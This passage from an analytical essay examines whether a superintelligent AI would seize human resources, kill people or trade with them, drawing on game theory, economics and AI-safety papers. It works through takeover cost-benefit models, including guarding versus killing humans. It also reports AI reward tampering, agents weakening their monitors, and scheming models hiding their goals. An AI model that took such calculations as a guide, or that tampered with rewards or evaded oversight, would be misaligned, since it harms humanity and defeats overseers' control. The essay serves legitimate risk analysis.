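Omohundro likewise expects AIs to take other agents' resources by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder, but the drive to acquire resources does not determine which method they choose. He recommends giving AIs cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws like those that usually keep human sociopaths from causing harm. By the estimates he cites, sociopaths make up 4% of the population but more than half of the people convicted of serious crimes. Law enforcement evidently restrains many people who lack a conscience, but less reliably than it restrains other people.

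Omohundro has even suggested a reason why weak agents might survive among strong ones. In the abstract of his talk *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), he proposes that agents in conflict would make themselves so complex that their rivals had to waste resources on understanding them. If setting hard problems is easier than solving them, some weaker agents could coexist with stronger ones. He bases this on the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP, which implies that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that any particular human defence was hard to breach.

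Another defence is open mainly to AIs. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent may benefit from changing its own goals to value revenge, even when taking it leaves the agent worse off, and then letting others see the change. An attacker would have to take the threat seriously. Humans cannot rewrite or display their goals in this way, so the technique might make AIs safer from each other without making people any safer.

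### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out to put the thesis into mathematics. Their model has one agent and a universe of n regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent allocates resources to the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its action can use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it values the universe at

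U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same in every state. If humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, it acts there only to obtain resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's main results concern "cheap lunches", their term for plans that produce new resources in a region and give back everything the agent put in. If the agent is indifferent to the region and can carry out such a plan with resources that its best overall plan leaves unused, then at least one optimal plan includes taking resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, every optimal plan includes taking some.

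The second result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the human region. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of that region is worth 5 to the agent. If resources from the region would improve the other regions by more than 5, every optimal plan still takes some of those resources.

They illustrate the model with a toy universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means the agent has burned it. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, every optimal plan burns all of the human region or all but one bit of it.

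An agent that cares about the region does not preserve it either. If it values 1s there, it sets some of the bits to 1, burns others, and leaves at most one 0. Any inhabitants who liked the original pattern lose it whether or not the agent cares about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares see this as a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would satisfy human preferences unless its own goals already captured them.

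### Where the breach cost enters

Burning a bit in the toy universe uses no energy, so the human region has no defences. Suppose the agent had to spend c units of energy to get past the guards around each human bit, so that it gained 1 − c from burning one. At c = 0.4 it would still burn the region. At c = 1.5 it would lose half a unit on every bit, so it would leave the region alone however many 0s it wanted to change elsewhere.

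Benson-Tilsen and Soares state the same condition in words. An indifferent agent strips a region whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses, so anyone who thinks the agent would leave humans alone has to argue that taking the resources would use at least as much as it yielded. They find this implausible because the biosphere is rich in energy and humans already gain a surplus from it with much weaker technology.

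The energy in the biosphere indicates how much an agent could gain, and human experience shows that extracting resources is feasible when nothing fights back effectively. Neither shows what it would take to overcome people with armies, or AIs that had promised to defend them. An attack would have to pass the local cost-benefit test, and the 2016 paper estimates only the benefit.

The theorems cover fewer attacks than the condition does. A cheap lunch has to return everything the agent puts in at every step. If an agent uses up missiles to capture a mine, the attack is not a cheap lunch, even if the mine is worth a thousand times as much as the missiles. The agent might well attack anyway, but the theorems don't show that it would.

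Taking resources doesn't have to involve force, since buying them also counts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade with humans as long as trade brings in more than force would, and they think this could last while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

The model also excludes the largest risks of attacking humans and of leaving them alone. What happens in a region depends only on its own state and the agent's actions there, and the agent can lose only the resources it has put in. An attack on humans therefore cannot provoke AIs in another region to rob the attacker, which rules out by assumption any loss from setting a precedent. For the same reason, humans who are left alone can never build anything that threatens the agent elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic, and they list competition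 between similarly powerful agents as a topic for further work.

### A motive is weaker when the odds are poor

An AI that would rather rule the world than share it may still have no reason to fight for it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares what an AI can expect from conflict and from cooperation. He argues that AIs which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity are less dangerous than an analysis of very powerful ones would suggest, because they are less likely to win and therefore less inclined to try.

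Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 100 to an AI, cooperation 60 and a failed takeover 0. The AI should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people offered it a deal worth 80, it would need a chance above 80%. But if they were about to shut it down and cooperation was worth only 5, a 6% chance would be enough.

Philosophers have also questioned how general the motive is. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the mathematical results on power-seeking rely on special assumptions, such as that the universe is divided into regions. Thorstad examines several of these results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* and, by Tarsney's account, concludes that they do not strongly support worries about catastrophe.

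Tarsney tries to preserve what is right in the thesis with a more general model, in which an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, he draws its goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. An intermediate goal is convergent, roughly, if most agents with random goals would have reason to pursue it.

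A small example shows why having more options tends to be useful for many different goals. Suppose one path lets an agent choose later between two outcomes, and the other leads only to a third. If each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the favourite lies on the first path two-thirds of the time. If the first path offered 99 outcomes and the second still offered one, the figure would be 99%.

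But Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. If one path leads to a choice between A and B and another to a choice between C and D, neither offers more power in any general sense, so we can't predict which path the agent will take without knowing what it wants. War and trade with humans might be like this, since each could lead to outcomes the other rules out.

He argues that the thesis is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it most prefers, whatever that is. The thesis is therefore least informative about an AI that still faces strong defenders.

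J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also considers agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. These tendencies count both for and against an attack that might fail, because it leaves a lot to chance but victory would give the agent more choices later.

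Random goals are a poor guide to AIs that people have deliberately trained. The thesis describes what to expect if nothing counteracts the tendency, and it is alarming only if developers cannot reliably remove that tendency. Tarsney thinks it is still unclear whether removing it will be difficult.

The economist Joshua Gans (2018) gives a different reason for restraint in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. An AI that wants to make paperclips might need to create a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI could use that power for its own ends and deprive the first of resources. The paperclip maker would face the same control problem that humans face with AI, so it might decide not to create the specialist.

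Consistent with Gans's argument, Omohundro expects an AI with many copies to go on protecting itself, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of the copies' commitment. Gans's argument fails if an AI can make itself more powerful without delegating, or if it knows how to give its delegates the right goals. A superintelligence is more likely than its human makers to work that out, so this restraint may not last.

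### Could humans build a rival?

How strong Soares's argument about rivals in *But why would the AI kill us?* is depends on how soon a second superintelligence could appear and who else could build one. The argument does not require the Earth to be worth anything to the AI.

The danger would be most immediate if several groups were close to building superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a widespread belief that the United States and China are racing to build it. If the loser were only months behind, the winner's AI would face an existing rival project, which would get closer to success every month the AI waited. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end with humans losing control of AI altogether.

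The argument is weaker if many superintelligences already exist. An AI that killed humans would still face all the other AIs, which could build rivals better than humans could. If humans posed a thousandth of the danger to this AI, killing them would remove that thousandth but might alarm the agents that pose the rest.

An AI worried about rivals also doesn't need to kill anyone if it can stop people from building rival AIs. It could destroy the most advanced computers and chip factories, then watch for attempts to replace them. Soares thinks killing people would be easier, because the monitoring would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to subvert it.

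The commenter who replied to Soares by proposing several AI police per person pointed out that the AI would only need more copies of machines it already used everywhere else. The same guards could look after the human habitat and run its technical infrastructure, so some of the resources spent on them would be needed to support people anyway.

### Is guarding cheaper than killing?

Guarding people would take very little energy. If the guards used as much as human bodies do, eight billion people and their guards would together need 1.6 terawatts, or about four parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The month's delay in the earlier illustration lost one part in 120 billion of the reachable universe, a fraction about 2,000 times as large. An AI willing to wait a month so that humans survive would hardly notice the additional energy used by guards.

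The remaining risk that people escape their guards could matter much more to the AI than the resources that go to people and guards. Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that people will eventually escape and build a rival that takes everything. The expected loss is then a trillionth of the AI's resources, about 240 times the share that goes to people and guards. In Christiano's estimate, too, the remaining risk can outweigh the resources used for guards.

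Killing has risks of its own. Let g be the share of its resources that the AI spends on sparing and guarding people, and u the chance that guarded humans cost it everything. Let a be the share it would spend on killing them, and v the chance that the killing leads to the loss of everything, perhaps because survivors retaliate or other powerful agents react. For small risks, guarding is the better choice when

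g + u < a + v

If g is one part in 120 billion, u is one in a trillion and a is close to zero, guarding is better for the AI when v is above about one in 107 billion. If v is one in a trillion, killing is better for the AI, although almost all of the difference comes from the month's delay rather than the guards. If the AI gained nothing from speed, g would fall to the energy figure, and the decision would depend almost entirely on u and v.

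Nobody knows how large either risk is. Soares may be right that monitoring is harder than killing, but that difficulty matters to an AI only if it leaves a larger risk or uses more resources. Guards much more capable than the people they watched might make u extremely small. But an AI would need billions of guards it could trust, which raises the delegation problem that Gans describes.

An AI would have to conquer people before it could guard them. Governments with armies would not willingly let it station police beside every person and inside every computer, so it would have to overcome much the same defences as an AI that intended to kill everyone. Guards would take few resources, which gives an AI a reason to spare people after it has won but does little to discourage it from fighting. It may even encourage the AI to fight by making victory easier to secure.

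People living under such guards would survive but would not be free. They could not build advanced AI or remove the guards, and might not be able to use a computer without supervision. If that lasted forever, they would be disempowered. They might keep courts for disputes among themselves, but their governments would no longer decide anything that the AI considered dangerous. The protected systems argument is supposed to explain why powerful agents would leave human institutions intact, but guarding that takes few resources gives those agents a reason to spare people while breaking the most important of those institutions.

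A negotiated limit would take less away from humans. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could help states monitor arms control agreements. Humans and an existing superintelligence might similarly agree to inspections of data centres and chip factories, which would reduce the fear of a rival without putting guards in every home. Each side would still need a reason to believe the other would keep the agreement.

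### Do today's AI agents respect rules that stand in their way?

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro predicted that an intelligent system with a reason to modify itself would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. Current AI agents provide a limited test of whether AI systems treat ordinary rules in a similar way.

One leading developer has seen a model attempt reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of its reward mechanism and rewards itself, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The attempts failed, but an AI that succeeded would have a reason to protect itself and gain power so that nobody could stop the rewards. The same paper cites experiments suggesting that AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. If so, greater capability does not by itself make agents more respectful of rules, though better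 training might still counteract the tendency.

Developers have also reported real incidents in which AI agents weakened the systems that were supposed to monitor them.

These findings are very weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. An agent that cheats on a task usually risks no more than a failed run, while an AI that attacked humanity might risk its existence for control of the reachable universe. No current agent has had a realistic chance to make that choice. Even a perfect record of good behavior would be weak evidence, because an AI that would probably lose a fight has reason to behave well even if it would attack with better odds.

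## Can being useful protect the weak?

An AI that could take everything people own may still gain more by leaving them able to produce. This incentive protects people only while they yield more than the AI could get from the land, energy and materials they use. Once it has a better use for those resources, even a very patient AI has no reason to keep the people.

The economist Henry Thompson gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines an AI that is indifferent to humans and wants zinc, which humans own. He considers four cases, with humans weaker in each case than in the one before.

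In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI. The AI gains more by stealing zinc than by buying it, unless people punish the theft. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing the AI than by tolerating the theft. Suppose they lose 10 units by tolerating it. If they would lose 6 by punishing the AI, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 15, the AI knows that nobody will act, and it steals. The AI could therefore keep each theft just small enough to go unpunished. People might punish small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones, but this case has only one round.

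If the AI is too strong to punish, people may still be able to leave. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If one takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less, and part of their zinc production goes with them. The AI can keep them by skimming, which means taking so little that moving isn't worthwhile. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This protection fails if the AIs collude or close their borders. People also can't take their mines and farmland with them, so an AI that mainly wants land loses little when they leave.

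### The bandit who stays

In Thompson's third case, people have nowhere to go. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1993 compared roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would take whatever it left. A stationary bandit controls a territory and does better by taking a regular share, since people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they make. Olson called this stake in the subjects' future output an encompassing interest.

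An AI could seize everything now and gain S, or it could collect a tax of T each year instead. After a seizure, people have less to work with and less reason to work, so the AI gets only s a year. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit a year from now. An AI with a d of 0.9 is indifferent between 90 units now and 100 next year.

Taxing people forever is worth

T + dT + d²T + … = T/(1 − d)

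Seizing everything is worth

S + ds + d²s + … = S + ds/(1 − d)

The AI taxes if T/(1 − d) is at least as large as S + ds/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

Compared with taxing, seizing gains the AI S − T this year and loses it T − s in every later year. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI gains 60 now and loses 30 a year afterwards, so under this condition it taxes if d is at least 60/90, or two-thirds. When d is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190, but when d is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110.

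Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal to train AIs to care only about the short term. Its supporters hope this would make AIs less likely to seek power, but in Thompson's model, a powerful AI with no interest in the future takes everything at once.

But a long life does not guarantee a high d. If an AI could earn 50% a year on what it seized, 100 units now would be worth as much to it as 150 next year, and its d would be two-thirds however long it expected to live. If it could double its investment every year, d would be 0.5 and it would seize everything, unless human output was also growing quickly. An AI might find returns that high when it starts to build its own industry, which is also when humans own most of what it needs.

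People who live under a stationary bandit may not keep much. Suppose they would produce 160 a year without taxes, and output falls in proportion to the tax rate. A 50% tax reduces output to 80 and raises 40, the most any rate can raise. People keep the other 40, a quarter of what they would have had. Thompson adds that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule if that encouraged people to produce more. He also applies the model to slavery. A patient slave-owner would give people food, healthcare and education as long as this increased what it could extract from them, so they would survive but be disempowered.

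### Refusing to produce

An AI with no long-term stake in people, for instance because it expects a rival to take them over soon, has no reason to tax them. For this case, Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of late precolonial west central Africa. Producers there faced traders strong enough to rob them. The producers could protect themselves by keeping little worth stealing and producing more only on credit, after the traders had paid.

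Thompson's humans likewise produce only enough zinc for their own needs until the AI pays in advance. The AI can rob them of the little they have, ignore them, or pay now and receive the zinc later. Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring the humans and using its resources elsewhere is worth 40. The AI pays in advance if, despite the delay, it values the zinc at 40 or more, which is 80% of its full worth. The humans keep the bargain because the AI would otherwise seize whatever they had.

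The weakness of this case is its assumption that the AI cannot force anyone to work. Slave-owners have seldom needed to pay in advance, because they could beat or starve people who refused. A superintelligence strong enough to ignore every government could presumably make the same threats. Thompson treats slavery as relevant to an AI with a long-term stake in people, but forced labour can also be profitable over a single season.

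He also assumes that robbing people who produce almost nothing isn't worth the effort. That is plausible if the AI wants only the zinc they have mined, but much less so if it also wants the land under their farms.

### A better use for the same land

Thompson's condition can hold only if T is greater than s. T is always greater in his model because a seizure damages human production and the AI does not replace what is lost.

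Suppose instead that the AI can use the same land and matter for machines that yield 50 a year. Then s is 50, and the condition requires d to be at least 60/50, or 1.2. Since d is always below 1, the humans are not protected, however patient the AI is. The AI gets 100 instead of 40 in the first year, and 50 instead of 40 in every later year. In the table, S stays at 100 and T at 40.

| Yearly yield after a seizure (s) | Lowest d at which the AI taxes |
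|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 | None below 1 |
| 50 | None below 1 |

A patient AI can be more dangerous than the short-sighted one Thompson warns against. Suppose the machines cost 200 to build, so that a seizure leaves the AI 100 worse off in the first year. The AI then taxes people if d is below about 0.93 and replaces them if d is higher, because only a patient AI will wait for the machines to recover their cost.

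This algebra underlies Soares's point in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could turn people's atoms into a better trading partner. In Thompson's terms, s rises as technology improves, while T is limited by what human bodies and brains can do. People could raise T by using better tools, but an AI could use those tools too.

### Bees, horses and cows

Honeybees offer some hope that being useful could protect people from a superintelligent AI. Humans could probably exterminate honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. This is an example of mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. The argument from mutualism is that greater abilities would help an AI find new ways to cooperate with people as well as new ways to kill them, so greater ability alone is no reason to expect it to kill them.

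The more capable an agent is, the more easily it can replace people. Farmers keep bees partly because nobody can build a cheaper pollinator, and a superintelligence would be much better than farmers at building substitutes. The argument that usefulness protects people is strongest when they can do tasks that an AI can't, and weakest when the AI is better at everything.

In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, Grace says she thinks people would trade with ants if they could talk to them. She also rejects the idea that a strong agent can always replace trade with theft, because trade can create things that did not exist before. Ants could clean the inside of pipes or chase other insects away from crops, and people would gain nothing comparable by robbing an ant hill. But she concedes that ants can do many things humans can't, while humans may eventually have no such advantage over AI. She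 wonders whether AIs will still want to trade with ants after they stop wanting to trade with people.

Horses lost most of their work to engines. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons to expect a better outcome for humans. Engines could replace horses almost perfectly, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. Unlike horses, humans can use new machines to become more productive. Humans also own the AIs, so they can spend the profits on goods and services that other humans provide. The first two reasons would weaken as AIs improved. The third assumes that human property is secure, so it cannot be a reason to expect AIs to respect that property.

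Cows are closer to the people in Thompson's slavery example. Farmers feed them and call the vet because healthy cows give more milk, and they slaughter a cow when its yield falls too far. An AI that valued people only for their output would have no direct reason to keep alive those who consumed more than they produced, such as the very old and the chronically ill. It might spare them because killing them would make everyone else less willing to work. Even then, usefulness would protect productive people much better than it would protect humanity as a whole.

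### Comparative advantage

Some economists think people could stay useful even to an AI that is better than them at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, which Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* traces to David Ricardo in 1817. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others to do it.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but disagrees with people who find it reassuring. He gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each job. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which without trade takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

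Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 2.25 buns for every hot dog it makes. Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so it has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get what they want. Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a simpler example. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the taxes herself would save $300 but lose her $500 of legal work.

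Betty can charge so much only because Alice's time is scarce. Suppose Alice could run a copy of herself for $2 an hour. The copy would do her taxes for $1, so Alice would never pay Betty more than that. Betty might still have a comparative advantage in tax returns, and would still be better off with the dollar than without it. But in a ten-hour day she would earn at most $10. If food and shelter cost her $20 a day, she could not live on her earnings.

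*On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that the theorem can be used to work out who should do which task, but not whether the market wage will be enough to live on. Rising living costs could also hurt workers whose wages had not fallen. If an AI would pay $30 a day to use the land that grows Betty's food, farmers have little reason to feed her for $20.

The economist Noah Smith thinks wages could nonetheless stay high, because something, such as the supply of chips, will probably always limit the number of AIs, and the available AIs will be busy with more valuable work. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* accepts his account of comparative advantage but not its extension to a world where AIs are better at everything. Factories can make more chips, and each new chip lowers the value of the work that AIs would have to give up to do a human's job, which limits what they would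 pay a human to do it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that whether being useful helps people depends on which resource the AI finds scarcest. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than humans at every job. If chips are its scarcest resource, it may hire people to maintain its servers and use every chip to look for primes. In exchange, it could give them something that takes few chips to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its chips than server maintenance. But if energy is its scarcest resource, people compete with it for energy just by staying alive. The AI would then prefer to seize the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark."

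One suggestion is that a more capable AI could build fusion reactors and run short of chips instead of energy. That would help weaker agents only if the AI didn't find a new use for the extra energy.

Thompson also relies on comparative advantage to explain why his AI would want zinc from people. Its computing power might be worth more in designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems than in mining. This gives the AI a good reason not to use its scarce computing power for mining, but a much weaker reason to leave the mine to humans if simple machines can work it with little supervision.

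### Why trade needs protection first

Ricardo's model of trade leaves out robbery. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the traders in the model own themselves and can support themselves if they refuse to trade. In its example, England's dictator conquers Portugal. The dictator would still want to divide the work between the two countries efficiently, but how the Portuguese fared would depend on the dictator's preferences. If they refused to work, they would die instead of supporting themselves.

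Yudkowsky gives a historical example, which the same essay quotes. He argues that Ricardo's law did not imply that Europeans would grow richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more than its owners' labour. He also argues that the law does not imply that the Earth uses its small share of sunlight better than a superintelligence could. In Thompson's model, s is larger than T in both cases.

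*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses cat videos to illustrate why an AI might be tempted to seize a person's energy. Suppose an AI that values such videos can make 500 with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person makes 100 a day, seizing a day's energy would give the AI 50,000. If the AI lost nothing by failing, even a one in 50,000 chance of success would gain it one extra video on average. The essay concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some guarantee of protection, but comparative advantage does not provide that guarantee.

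Being useful can still deter an attack on a weak agent that has defenders. Suppose an AI would gain 100 by seizing a mine and would lose 90 in the attack. If it has no other dealings with the miners, it attacks. If they also sell it services worth 20 more to it than the best substitute, an attack that ended those sales would leave it 10 worse off. If it could get equally good services elsewhere on the same terms, it would lose nothing when the sales ended, and the attack would leave it 10 better off. Usefulness therefore adds to the other losses that deter an attacker, but only by the amount that the weak agent's services are worth above the best substitute.

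### Can contracts make peace worth more than war?

Salib and Goldstein propose a legal way to make trade more valuable. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that they think current law creates, with these payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it, and present law lets the AI's owner do either at any time.

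A promise not to switch AIs off would not reliably solve the problem. If humans controlled an obedient AI but gave it 1,500 of their 5,000, both sides would have a reason to accept, because the AI would get more than the 1,000 it expects from a war and humans would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split works, because the AI still needs at least 1,000, which leaves humans with at most 2,999. AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

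Humans and AIs could not sign an enforceable contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. For example, an AI could invent a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce that bargain.

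In one model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that holds only for very patient traders. If each exchange is worth d times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth just 3,000. The threshold corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 if the two sides trade once a day, and about 0.97 if they trade once a week. Frequent or valuable trade can therefore keep the peace between fairly impatient agents, but occasional trade may not.

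Salib and Goldstein also require that the trading have no fixed last round. This is a serious problem if human labour is going to lose its value. An AI that can predict when people will stop being useful knows roughly when profitable trade will end. As that date approaches, it has less trade to lose by attacking.

Even when trade is worth more than war, peace is not certain. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights early, while humans could still force them to work, would be a convincing sign that humans meant to cooperate, because humans would be giving something up.

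They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce gives people a stake in peace. They are weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave, because neither side in these cases could replace the other with something it had built.

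Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to what they call moderate-power AIs, which would have some chance against humanity but would risk a lot by fighting. Rights make little difference to weaker AIs, which humans can control anyway. An AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human labour would attack with or without rights. They accept that trade in resources alone would protect people only until those resources had changed hands. After that, protection would depend on human work remaining valuable.

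Rights could also help a moderate AI become powerful enough to stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. The law might forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from getting better at particular tasks that humans still do best. The second rule would keep people useful by restricting their competitors. It would work only if humans could enforce it against the AIs it held back, so people's usefulness would result from human power and could not replace it.

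Another of their suggestions would protect people even if no one wanted human labour. In an emergency, humans could trigger a system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips. AIs would lose something they value highly, while people could still do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. The threat would stop working once AIs had chip factories that humans could not reach.

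## Could superintelligences agree on rules that leave humans out?

AIs may need law to protect them from each other without needing it to protect humans. People have often kept strict property law among themselves while denying its protection to slaves, colonised peoples and animals. The strength of this objection depends on whether AIs could trust each other enough to rob humans together, and whether they would see humans as a separate group or as ordinary owners who happen to be weak.

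### An order without human members

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't claim to know whether there will be a society of AIs. An early breakthrough might give one AI control of the world. Several AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or merge their minds to avoid costly competition. In any of these cases, no independent AIs would remain that needed property law.

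If many AIs did stay separate, they could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they had negotiated a trade. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why such a pact would reserve most of the Earth for humans, who could offer little resistance. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer steals from people. If AIs saw humans this way, an AI could rob humans without losing other AIs' trust or setting a precedent for theft between AIs.

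They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running over a board with options written on it. They are confident that the human residents would soon hold the real power, though nobody could predict how the arrangement would end. The comparison leaves out that humans, unlike mice, can talk and sign contracts, and already run the legal system that AIs would be joining.

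Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect disaster. He thinks that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, the obvious outcome would be that the 20 cooperated with each other and not with humans. He argues that humans couldn't take part in the agreements AIs would make by reading each other's code, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

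AIs might also have less use for general rules than people do. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract, traces the value of such rules to human limitations. People can process only so much information, favour some people over others, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. That would be bad for humans, because a general rule against theft protects even people whom its enforcers don't care about, while AIs that decided each case separately could choose not to protect humans.

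Some AIs might not need a pact. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told Roko that many AIs could be copies of a few models with the same goals. He thought many readers underrated Roko's argument, but he was worried about scheming models, which hide their real goals from their developers. A firm can often catch an employee who steals because a colleague gains by reporting the theft, but an AI gains nothing by reporting a copy that is pursuing the same goal.

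Roko replied that like-minded people sometimes take over companies in much the same way, and that the remedy is to identify the schemers and shut them out of the economy. He thinks this would be fairly easy because moderately coordinated schemers tend to scheme early and often. That may be true of careless schemers, but a patient one that behaved well until it could win would be hard to detect.

### How a program can make a promise

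AIs with different goals would have to trust each other to rob humans together, since each might betray the others. Game theorists have found a way for computer programs to establish that trust. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other before they act.

Suppose two AIs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ordinary players would both defect, as in Salib and Goldstein's model. But suppose each AI submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each AI gets 3. This is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither AI can gain by switching programs. An AI that switched to any other program would face defection and get at most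 1.

Tennenholtz also proves that, with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure with all the others working against it. Suppose two AIs and humanity divide an income of 100, and all three can submit programs. If each AI could secure 20 against everyone else and humans could secure only 1, then a split of 50, 49 and 1 could be an equilibrium, and so could a split of 35, 35 and 30. The theorem therefore implies that the least humans might get depends on how well they can defend themselves, but it doesn't predict that AIs would exclude humans.

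If agents cooperate only with identical programs, an extra space in the code could end their cooperation. Oesterheld (2018) therefore looks for a sturdier arrangement in *Robust program equilibrium*. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) use mathematical proof instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

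Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, both FairBots would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The formal system can prove this from the two programs' code, so it can also prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate.

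FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this wasteful, so they designed PrudentBot. To cooperate, PrudentBot also requires proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The table gives each program's payoff against the others.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against DefectBot |
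|---|---|---|---|---|
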